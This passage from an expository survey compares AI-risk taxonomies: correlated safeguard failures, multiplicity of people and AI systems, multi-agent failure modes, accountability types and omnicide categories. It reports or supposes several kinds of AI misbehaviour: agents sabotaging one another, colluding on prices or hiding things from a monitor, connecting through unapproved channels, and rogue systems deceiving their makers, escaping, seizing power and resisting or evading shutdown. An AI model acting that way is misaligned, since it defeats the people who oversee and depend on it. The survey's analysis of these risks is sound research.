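Suppose there is a one in four chance that regional wars wreck international cooperation during the century, and that this makes every factor five times as high:

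| | *c* | *g* | *e* | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation holds (75%) | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Cooperation breaks down (25%) | 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 1 in 320 |
| Average of each column | 20% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,250 |

The average factors are the same as before, so multiplying them would again give 1 in 5,000. The true figure is four times as high because the layers tend to be weak at the same time. A catastrophe is a sign that cooperation has probably broken down, so the correct values are 17.5% for *g* and about 2.3% for *e*. In this example, keeping the peace would reduce the risk far more than halving any one factor.

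Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers. These interactions can weaken or strengthen the defences. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might delay research on a treatment but might also hinder terrorists. The paper does discuss "risk factors", which weaken the defences without threatening extinction themselves. Examples include regional wars and a global catastrophe that leaves humanity unable to survive a second one soon afterwards.

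Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a smaller-scale example, the runway collision at Tenerife, which is the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife, and the congestion forced taxiing aircraft onto the runway used for take-off. This removed the usual precaution of keeping taxiing and departing planes on separate routes before the two planes met. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to work on such factors or on particular risks.

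The Fukushima accident, which Avin and colleagues used to illustrate institutional failure, also shows how layers can fail together. Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* recounts that the tsunami flooded the emergency diesel generators, some of the backup batteries and the systems that operators needed to monitor the reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), found that the operator's probability studies had not considered a flood that disabled several systems at once. In 1991, a leaking pipe had already sent water into a room with emergency power equipment. One generator at Unit 6 survived and powered the cooling of Units 5 and 6, which reached a safe state. Their reactors were also producing less heat because they had been shut down for some time.

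The number of safeguards can therefore be a poor guide to safety. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable safeguard may deserve priority if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

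*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four successive layers of protection against AI destroying humanity. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If neither happens, the AI systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). The paper assesses each layer assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each then has a 50% chance of failing, the risk that AI destroys humanity is 6.25%.

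Grossi (2025, *What are the odds?*) accepts the formula but doubts that 50% is a neutral guess for oversight. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseer is aligned. If half of oversight's chance of success depends on aligned AI, that chance falls from 50% to 25% when alignment fails, and the total risk rises to about 9.4%. Grossi adds that a failed attempt at one layer can weaken a later one. If a ban cut off research funding and powerful AI arrived anyway, the methods for controlling it might be out of date.

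*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the objection by criticizing models that treat the holes in each layer as random, since the structure of the whole system determines where failures occur. It recommends designs that remove the hazard over those that add another barrier.

### When an adversary adapts

An intelligent adversary may respond to every layer of defense, whereas an asteroid does not change course when people build a telescope. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticize a similar calculation used for terrorism, which multiplies the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the damage. They imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and always picks the third, so the attacks ranked as most likely never happen.

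Secrecy does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Without defences, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at both. Protecting only B's target would save 540,000 lives on average. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it would not, splitting the defences would save more, 576,000 on average. If the attacker can learn little in advance, concentrating on B is better. The best division of effort therefore depends on what the attacker will know, which the product leaves out.

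Brown and Cox's defender divides money between targets, but a similar problem arises with layers. An attacker who sees that governments have become good at containing outbreaks may choose another weapon, so *g* falls for pandemics but the overall danger falls much less.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note briefly that an agent who wants nobody to survive could defeat resilience more easily by anticipating people's survival plans and countering them. They do not work out how an adversary active at every stage would change the product. Such an adversary could conceal its preparations, cut communications once the attack began, and then hunt for shelters. An AI system able to deceive the people who built and tested it would probably also be good at the other two tasks, so *g* and *e* could both be close to 100% once prevention had failed. If so, the argument about asteroids would apply to two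 layers, and most of the effort should go into prevention.

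## Classifying AI risk by how many people and how many systems are involved

In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' AI scenario, a single system turns against people, but a catastrophe might instead come from many AI systems, each doing roughly what its own user asked. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, therefore include an axis called multiplicity, which is how many people and how many AI systems are involved. They use it mainly to organize research that might prevent human extinction, so it sorts research problems as well as risks.

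### The four cases

Delegation means that people hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. Critch and Krueger prefer this word to "alignment". It is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means for a system to be aligned with several people who disagree. The name of each case gives the number of people first and the number of AI systems second:

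| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Single/single | A passenger tells a self-driving car where to go |
| Single/multi | A taxi company runs a fleet of self-driving cars |
| Multi/single | A city committee oversees one system that controls all the traffic lights |
| Multi/multi | Passengers in rival companies' self-driving cars share a road |

Counting people and systems takes some judgement. The taxi company counts as one person if its staff agree well enough that an AI system can treat their wishes as those of an individual, though Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that standard. AI systems count as separate if each exchanges far more information internally than it does with the others. A car's cameras, computer and brakes form one system, while cars in a fleet that occasionally message each other count as many.

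Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also separate few people from many, but they count the people whose actions cause the harm and define "many" as 100,000 or more. In this section's scheme, the important distinction is between one person and two, because two people can want different things.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

Delegation goes well only if people have three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command when the other two fail, for example by shutting the system down. Crossing these with the four cases gives 12 cells, in which Critch and Krueger place 29 directions for research:

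| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The problem of control depends on how many people and systems are involved. With one self-driving car, the problem is returning control to the driver safely. With a fleet, stopping every car at once might block the roads even if each car stops safely. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where one doctor can safely take a sick day but not all of them at once. When a committee oversees one system, someone must decide whether a shutdown needs every member's consent or any member can order it. When many people each have their own system, one owner might alter theirs in a way that endangers everyone else.

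The only empty cell in the grid is control of many systems by one person. Critch and Krueger describe problems in that cell but no research that could begin on them. One problem is how to define "shutting down" for a system that can first send a copy of its code to another machine. The number of research directions in each of the other cells is a poor measure of how neglected that cell is, because a direction that would help in several cells appears only in the earliest one.

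### The separate list of risk types

The 12 cells show who is delegating and what they need to be able to do, but not how a disaster would come about. Critch and Krueger cover that in a separate list about "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which people could not stop even if they all agreed to. Such AI would not have to surpass people at everything, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent host by multiplying too fast for the immune system.

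If people deployed prepotent AI and humanity could not survive the result, these questions would determine the type of risk:

1. Was no single team mainly responsible for developing it? If so, the type is uncoordinated development.
2. Did the team fail to recognize that it would be unstoppable? (Unrecognized prepotence)
3. Did the team fail to recognize that humanity could not survive it? (Unrecognized misalignment)
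4. Did it go into use without the team's permission? (Involuntary deployment)
5. If every answer is no, the type is voluntary deployment.

The first "yes" determines the type, so every event of this kind fits exactly one type. However, the order of the questions means that the type can omit some causes. If thieves release a system whose power its developers never recognized, the event counts as unrecognized prepotence, which leaves out the theft.

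The list also considers the number of developers, whereas multiplicity refers to the number of people who delegate. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a group runs an AI system that manages machine-learning projects online. The system lacks a key ability it would need to be prepotent. Another group then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the system finds it and becomes unstoppable. Neither group created the unstoppable system alone, and improving one team's safety checks might not have prevented it.

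Four social conditions make these risks more likely: races between developers, the displacement of people from the economy, the weakening of human abilities through dependence on AI, and poor discussion of the risks. Critch and Krueger do not claim that these four are exhaustive. For most research directions, they name the risk types the work might reduce, which connects the list to the grid. For example, tools for inspecting an AI system's reasoning could help a team recognize that the system is dangerous.

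### From one person and one system to many

Most research on catastrophic AI risk had concentrated on the single/single case. Critch and Krueger accept that this work is necessary but expect the case to be short-lived. If a company learns how one person can reliably direct one powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the founders may disagree about how to use it, so the system will soon have to serve many people. The company can also make money by selling copies, and competitors will try to build their own, so there will soon be many systems. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the multiplicity thesis.

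If Critch and Krueger are right, solving the single/single problem leaves the other cases unsolved and may make them arrive sooner. A method for getting an AI system to follow one person's wishes helps researchers who study groups, but it may also make companies more willing to release their systems, which will then interact in ways the designers did not plan for. People usually learn from premature releases by correcting their mistakes, but they can't correct one that causes extinction. Critch and Krueger therefore want researchers to work on the multi/multi case before anyone needs the answers.

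Critch and Krueger also describe a more optimistic view, that people will manage powerful AI through ordinary politics and institutions. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The precedent for the pessimistic view is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden plunge in US share prices. The difference in speed seems important, because the crash left no time for the kind of negotiation that diplomats spent years on to protect the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger do not predict which precedent AI will follow, but they think it wise to prepare for the worse one.

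### Three ways for many agents to fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, examine the cases with many AI systems in more detail. They leave out any risk that could arise in much the same way with only one. Their first axis depends on whether the agents (AI systems that act with some autonomy) have the same goals, and whether people want them to cooperate. It has three failure modes:

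- Miscoordination: agents have the same goal but fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict: agents have different goals that partly overlap, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when people want them to compete. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, adoption raised margins by 9% in markets with competitors, and by 28% in those with just two.

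These modes fit the multiplicity cases only loosely. Miscoordination is most likely in the single/multi case, because one owner can give every agent the same goal. Conflict between faithful agents usually requires owners who want different things, so it belongs mainly to multi/multi. Collusion can occur in either case. Rival shops' agents might fix prices, and an AI system that monitors another for a developer might help the other system hide something from the developer.

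The second axis consists of seven risk factors, the mechanisms that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | What happens |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections alters the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in feedback loops |
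| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats |
| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new openings for attack |

Crossing the axes gives 21 cells. One of them, miscoordination through information asymmetry, includes a driving experiment in which Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described each traffic scene to both. The two trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

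Both models had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, so this was miscoordination rather than conflict. There was an information asymmetry because each model followed a convention the other had not learned. Testing either model alone, in its own country's traffic, would presumably have revealed no problem. A shared rule or a quick exchange of messages might have solved the problem, though drivers do not always have time for messages. Hammond and colleagues also list the experiment under selection pressures because training had given the models their incompatible habits, so even this simple case falls into two cells.

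Hammond and colleagues classify 13 case studies in this way, filling fewer than half of the grid's 21 cells. They assign no failure mode to five of these, including the flash crash, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They attribute the crash to network effects and destabilising dynamics. They explain that some failures come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than their goals, and that the risk factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The grid is therefore better for working out why a group of agents failed than for assigning each risk to a single cell.

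### Whether aligned systems would help people cooperate

An AI system that served its user well could presumably help that user get along with other people. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that AI might find compromises people have missed, monitor agreements or act as a mediator. If so, perhaps researchers should solve the single/single problem first and use the resulting systems to help with the rest.

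This is most plausible for miscoordination. Agents with the same goal have no reason to deceive one another, and Hammond and colleagues expect these failures to become rarer as AI improves. But progress may be slow. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, agents in several tests could reason about their own interests but failed to coordinate in a way that served them. The review also calls for more research before drawing firm conclusions about how such agents interact.

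Conflict is harder to solve. Imagine two companies that must each decide whether to delay a product for safety tests, with these profits in millions of dollars:

| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 40, B earns 120 |
| A releases now | A earns 120, B earns 40 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

Releasing now earns each company more, whatever the other does. If each asks a faithful AI adviser how to maximize its own profit, and neither can bind the other, both will release and earn 70 instead of 100. The advisers may well propose a joint delay, but the deal will hold only if each company can check that the other is complying and penalize cheating.

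The two companies might fail to agree even on a deal they could enforce, because each has a reason to exaggerate how much a delay would hurt it. Hammond and colleagues point out that such bargaining failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not remove them. People may also buy AI to gain an advantage over competitors. And AI systems that can resolve human disputes may still have disputes of their own.

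Software agents do have one advantage over people because they can read each other's code. Critch and Krueger cite theoretical work in which this allows forms of cooperation that agents with private code could not achieve. It can also allow new kinds of mutual harm. Agents that cooperate well may do so in ways that harm people, and Hammond and colleagues warn that collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as AI becomes more capable. The case for leaving coordination to aligned systems is therefore much weaker for conflict and collusion.

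Anthropic's recent experiment *Project Deal* tested this more directly. AI agents traded goods for the company's employees on its messaging platform, posting items, making offers and closing deals without human intervention once trading had started. The company ran the market four times and used one run to decide which goods actually changed hands. This is a small multi/multi case in favourable conditions, since a buyer and a seller can both gain from a trade and the people represented all worked for the same company.

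In August 2026 Anthropic published eight experiments on groups of agents, including one in much less favourable conditions. According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), three virtual machines each ran an identical copy of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and a fourth held a Python program that all three agents could change. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) explains that each agent had instructions to convert the program into a different language, such as Go. The agents attacked one another. *When AI Agents Clash*, another account of the study, describes sabotage and escalation.

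One company ran all three agents, but their instructions represented three users with incompatible wishes, so the experiment resembles the multi/multi case. Making each agent follow its instructions more faithfully would not have helped, and might have made the conflict worse. It would probably have helped if an agent had stopped and told its user about the conflict. The test was designed so that the agents could not all succeed, and it doesn't show how often such conflicts would arise in ordinary use.

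According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the eight experiments included all three of Hammond and colleagues' failure modes. In addition to the sabotage, there was collusion among agents that set prices. Some agents building software together kept to their own files to avoid conflict, which is presumably the example of miscoordination.

### Counting copies of the same model

Anthropic's study also found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, so one poor decision is likely to recur across many of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise concludes from an incident with real agents that when one copy starts to misbehave, others are likely to follow. It recommends that any AI monitor be a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family.

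Copies of the same model make it harder to say how many systems are involved. By Critch and Krueger's test, a thousand copies on separate machines are a thousand systems, because they exchange little information. But if they all make the same mistake at once, the danger is closer to that of one very large system. Dung and Mai's ten safeguards raised the same problem, since nine of them added nothing if all ten always failed together. Critch and Krueger partly anticipated this problem, and suggest designing each AI system to allow for the possibility that it has many copies and to consider what would happen if they all acted alike.

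The number of systems involved can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. *Guardrails Between Agents* mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents made contact through a shared package cache (a store of software components), and most of the agents active there took part in an attack. The UK AI Security Institute found separate runs of one model both coordinating and interfering with each other through public code repositories. The multiplicity thesis explains how people's incentives increase the number of AI systems, but in these incidents the agents connected through channels that nobody had approved. Classifying each agent or run as a single system would have missed the danger, so using the axis well also means asking which channels could connect the systems.

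It may then be unclear whose wishes the agents are serving. *Agents of Chaos*, a three-week study of autonomous agents in February 2026, describes 16 cases, half of them harmful. It finds no settled answer to who had delegated the authority to act or who should be held responsible for the harm.

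## Classifying AI risk by who is accountable

*Agents of Chaos* left open who should be accountable for the harm that AI agents do. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), short for "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI", uses a similar question to classify risks. It sorts them by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. It covers harm to a whole society, from widespread injustice or damage to the financial system up to human extinction. Many of its cases therefore fall well short of a global catastrophe. Critch and Russell chose accountability because it affects where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

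### A tree of yes-or-no questions

The starting point is that AI technology has helped bring about such a harm. Five questions follow, and the first "no" determines the type:

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
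| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the harm belongs to Type 6, state weaponization.

Critch and Russell borrowed this design from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. A fault tree starts from the failure the engineers want to avoid and branches on conditions, usually whether some part is working. If the answers at every branching point cover all the possibilities, so do the ends of the branches. Critch and Russell's scheme uses yes-or-no questions, so every harm reaches exactly one end, which makes the scheme both exhaustive and exclusive.

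This reasoning works only if each question has an answer. The last four questions ask what the creators expected and intended, and they may have no answer if several companies built different systems for different purposes. Critch and Russell fault an earlier taxonomy by Yampolskiy for assuming that creators share one intention. Type 1 removes these cases before the tree reaches those questions, and Critch and Russell describe it as a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive. Type 1 is therefore a mixed category, grouped mainly by the lack of anyone to blame.

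*TASRA* also warns that a scheme can be exhaustive but worthless. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm and help nobody. A taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful measures. When Critch announced the paper on a forum in 2023, he hoped it would persuade more people to use logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks. Whether it should depends on whether its six types reveal such risks or measures.

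### The production web

In one of the two stories about Type 1, scientists release a free algorithm that makes predictions about people from their public and purchasable data. Employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested within a year. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police also use the algorithm, and because unemployment predicts theft, they arrest more unemployed people. The algorithm then uses news of those arrests in its next predictions. Each user has an ordinary reason for consulting the algorithm, but together they trap a whole group of people in a cycle of unemployment and arrest.

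The other story extends this to all of humanity. An earlier version appeared in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post about ways humanity could die out without any single human or automated agent being the cause. In the 2023 version, events unfold as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language ability with planning. Competing companies use it to build assistants for managers, which soon do most of the managers' work. One company builds an assistant for engineers that can also upgrade the management assistants.
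2. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Goods become cheaper, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country.
3. Highly automated companies make deals faster, so they prefer to trade with one another. Companies that insist on keeping human workers can't match their prices. Almost all of them automate or close.
4. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing become able to supply everything the others need. This closed loop is the "production web". It still sells cheap goods to people but needs nothing from them.
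5. Auditors cannot follow what the companies are doing, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the web for their basic needs and are unable to stop it.
6. The companies deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people manage to shut the web down and then endure decades of hardship, possibly with famine. At worst, they go to war with the companies or die before they can organize.

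The systems in the story learn their aims by imitating business leaders, and end up pursuing a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Nobody gives a company a harmful aim. Critch and Russell attribute the outcome to competition for speed and to people failing to agree on when to slow down. They compare the situation to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

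Responsibility may not be the real problem here. A company whose AI served its shareholders well would presumably not use up the air they breathe, so the story could be about many systems that each have the wrong aims. But competition could produce a similar result even with systems that served their shareholders faithfully, as it did for the two companies deciding whether to delay a product for safety tests. Each company's shareholders would receive all its profits and suffer only a small part of the damage it did. The harm belongs to Type 1 on either reading, because many companies built the systems. Better-designed assistants might be enough if the aims are at fault, but competitive pressure calls for rules that bind every company.

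### The flash crash as a precedent

Critch and Russell's real example of Type 1 is the 2010 flash crash, which they say took over $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market in minutes. Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) that the Dow Jones share index fell 573 points, or about 5.5%, in five minutes. That left it 9.16% below the previous day's close. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, and the whole swing took roughly 20 minutes. Critch and Russell's figure is about right, though Bloomberg Law's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Spoofing* (2016) puts the temporary loss at slightly less than $1 trillion.

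Critch and Russell add that people intervened afterwards and reversed the damage, which is only partly true. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, and the SEC, an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds in a heavily traded futures contract that tracks the stock market, and its price then rebounded. People helped later, when the exchanges cancelled trades made at wildly unrealistic prices in 286 securities. But the automatic pause is arguably the more useful precedent for the production web, because it acted as fast as the problem developed.

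The crash fits Type 1 fairly well. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) explains how the SEC and CFTC inquiry reconstructed it. One firm used an algorithm with no limit on price or time to sell 75,000 futures contracts, and it sold them faster than buyers could absorb them. The order changed how other traders' algorithms behaved. As prices plunged, many firms withdrew because they had reached their risk limits or stopped trusting their data, which left even fewer buyers. High-speed traders did not directly cause the fall, but they sold as prices dropped. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner's statement on the final report, concluded that "there was no one culprit".

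Six years later, however, the CFTC (2016) announced that the trader Navinder Sarao had admitted to manipulating the same futures market on several days, including the day of the crash. This does not necessarily change the type, because the tree sorts harms by whether one group was *primarily* accountable, and Sarao was one contributor among many. His admission does show that a Type 1 harm can include deliberate wrongdoing, which the label omits.

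Critch and Russell mostly recommend regulation for Type 1 risks. They compare algorithms with food containing traces of lead. Nobody can detect the lead in a single meal, but small amounts accumulate and damage mental health, so regulators test food. In 2023 the United States had no comparable regulator for algorithms. *TASRA* proposes that companies report how they use computing resources, as they already do for money. It also calls for one or more institutions to monitor how the world's algorithms interact, including whether people could still shut them down. Such an institution would need a new discipline combining engineering, economics, law and political theory.

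### When one group is accountable

The other five types cover harms with an identifiable creator. In a story about Type 2, a free chatbot gives advice to people under stress. It does well in a six-month trial, then becomes so popular that over half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. It often advises users to distance themselves from the source of their stress. When a whole group of friends receives this advice, leaving a job or college feels much safer, and many do so together. The trial did not reveal this effect because it did not include groups of friends.

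Critch and Russell recommend professional standards that push developers to predict such outcomes, and AI systems that can estimate and limit their own impact. Like Critch and Krueger, they want each system to take into account how many copies of it are running, since a million chatbots that each sent somebody to Central Park for lunch would make the park unbearably crowded. Each copy would need at least a rough idea of how many others there are.

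In Type 3, the creators expect their AI to have a large impact but think it will be good. For example, governments adopt an AI mediator that learns to increase its own use. It settles minor disputes, which pleases the officials involved, while making treaties so complicated that governments cannot manage without it. Trade slowly declines, and wars become more frequent.

One proposed remedy is the "assistance game", a way of designing an AI system to serve a person's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. The system learns about these preferences from the person's behaviour, so deceiving the person would make what it learns less reliable. Critch and Russell acknowledge that designers can set up the game wrongly, and that the system might change the preferences it is supposed to serve. A mediator between governments also has to serve many people at once, as in the multi/single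 case in the previous section.

Type 4 covers creators who foresee a substantial risk and accept it in pursuit of profit or influence. In the paper's story, a company automatically tests variations of its product and gains users when the product leads people to create problems for one another that only the company can solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can interpret the testing system. Critch and Russell want enforceable industry norms, regular examination of how products affect users, and AI systems that people can understand. Understandable systems would make it harder for a company to ignore the harm it causes.

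For Type 5, they imagine criminals loading explosives onto delivery drones. Their main technical remedy is program obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can take it apart. A company could release a tool that describes images but rejects pictures of people, and scramble the whole program so that an attacker could not remove the check. The methods with rigorous guarantees were still too inefficient for practical use in 2023.

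This would do little to restrain a state with its own strong AI laboratories. For Type 6, which includes mass killing by military drones, Critch and Russell suggest using AI to broker peace treaties and developing ways for rivals to share control of powerful systems. They admit this may be a long shot. They also note that a mediator might reach a deal by exploiting the two sides' different beliefs. For instance, a bet can look good to both parties but really favour only one.

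The remedies are specific enough to be useful by Critch and Russell's standard, but the types are harder to apply than they look in the tree. A company that makes delivery drones does not intend to harm anyone, so the criminal case is Type 5 only if the person who modifies the drone counts as its creator. If the manufacturer counts as the creator, the same attack is Type 2, 3 or 4. In a footnote, Critch and Russell suggest Type 3 "or perhaps Type 5" for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hate speech online.

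Like Critch and Krueger's list of risk types, the tree discards information by stopping at the first decisive answer. Its five yes-or-no questions lead to only six endings. As separate axes, they would give 32 combinations, although some would make no sense, such as harm that the creators intended but did not anticipate. If 20 companies each knew that their products were damaging society and sold them anyway, the harm would be Type 1, and the label would not show their indifference.

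### Where a rogue AI belongs

None of the questions concerns what the AI system itself is trying to do. Suppose a company builds a system that it expects to be safe and very useful, but the system deceives its makers, escapes and seizes power. One company is accountable, and it expected a major impact but no substantial risk, so this is Type 3, the same type as the mediator that made treaties too complicated.

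The type of harm would depend on what the company expected, even if the system behaved the same way. The harm would be Type 2 if the company had thought of the system as a minor research prototype, and Type 4 if it had foreseen a substantial risk and gone ahead. In 2023, shortly before *TASRA* appeared, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A signatory whose system later escaped would find it hard to claim that they had not expected a substantial risk.

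An accountability scheme has good reason to leave out a category for harm caused by the AI's own aims, since it might give developers an excuse. Courts cannot usefully fine or imprison an AI system, but they can penalize the people who designed, tested and released it, and the prospect of a penalty may make those people more careful. Experts also tend to consider developers responsible for addressing AI risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, while the people most vulnerable to the risks received a median of 2 or 3 for most of them.

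The approach is less helpful when nobody is left to hold accountable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI system that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, and that keeps running after its owner is gone. The system or the world around it might change so that it begins to cause harm, and a search for a responsible person or company could find no one. The tree would still assign a type, but the type would not identify anyone who could put things right.

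Classifying a rogue AI by its makers' expectations also hides what kind of danger it poses. The mediator has learned to maximize the wrong measure, and its developers could correct this once they noticed. A system that knows its makers would object and conceals its plans may defeat the tests they use to check their corrections. *TASRA* discusses deception and resistance to shutdown under Type 3, but it gives both systems the same label. Shah and colleagues put the first under mistakes and the second under misalignment because they need different countermeasures.

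Recognizing that an AI system has aims need not excuse its developer. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that AI systems behave intentionally in a functional sense because they pursue goals, leaving aside whether they are conscious. Understanding this behaviour could help people distinguish sources of harm, much as courts distinguish premeditated acts from mistakes. A classification could therefore record what the system was trying to do and, separately, which people should have prevented the harm.

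### Classifying by the intent to kill

Critch gave the AI's own intentions a category two years later. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether an intent to kill lies behind the event and, if so, who has it. This gives five categories, each with a fictional scenario:

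| Category | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Unintentional | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and most people starve. |
| Intentional, by states | Countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line, and the attacks escalate into a world war. |
| Intentional, by institutions | During a conflict between robotics companies and governments, one company releases deadly pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its staff. |
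| Intentional, by individuals | Terrorists rehearse in a simulated world until they have a workable plan to kill everyone. |
| Intentional, by AI | A social media AI obtains a more capable system, and together they seize power. The AI rulers later harvest living things, including people, for materials. |

Critch and Tsimerman state that any omnicide falls into at least one of these categories. Their argument resembles the one for the 2023 tree. Either there is an intent to kill or there is not, and the "unintentional" category covers every case without one. A scenario might fit several categories, so they suggest assigning it to the first that fits, in the order of the table. AI comes last, so a scenario counts as killing by AI only if it fits none of the human categories.

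An event counts as intentional if somebody means to kill some people and almost everybody dies as a result. Critch and Tsimerman compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which killing a bystander while trying to murder someone else is still murder. The drone war is therefore intentional even if no government wanted to wipe out humanity. The classification depends on what caused most of the deaths. In the unintentional scenario, machines deliberately kill some violent protesters, but that is not why everyone else starves. If the killings had caused the collapse of farming, the scenario would count as intentional.

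The two schemes differ in several ways:

| | Critch and Russell (2023) | Critch and Tsimerman (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Any harm to a whole society | Killing of all or almost all humans |
| First question | Is one group primarily accountable? | Is there an intent to kill? |
| Unintended harm | Types 1 to 4 | One category |
| Intended harm | By criminals or states | By states, institutions, individuals or AI |
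| Remedies | Proposals for every type | None |

Critch and Tsimerman wanted to answer people who hear that AI could cause human extinction and ask how. They leave out remedies because most involve political choices about who should hold the power to prevent an omnicide. They also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, so their five categories are exhaustive only for extinction by killing.

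The 2025 scheme is better than the 2023 tree at separating a rogue AI from an ordinary design mistake, but worse at separating degrees of human fault. If a company sold a product despite foreseeing that it might kill almost everyone as a side effect, the 2023 tree would classify the result as willful indifference. The 2025 scheme would classify it as unintentional omnicide, the same category it would use if the company had no warning.

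## Malicious use, racing, organizational failure and rogue AI

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for a general audience, divides catastrophic AI risks into four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. This scheme separates a disaster an AI company causes by rushing to beat a competitor from one it causes because its managers ignored a warning when nobody was rushing them. Critch and Tsimerman would call both disasters unintentional if they killed almost everyone.

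### The four sources

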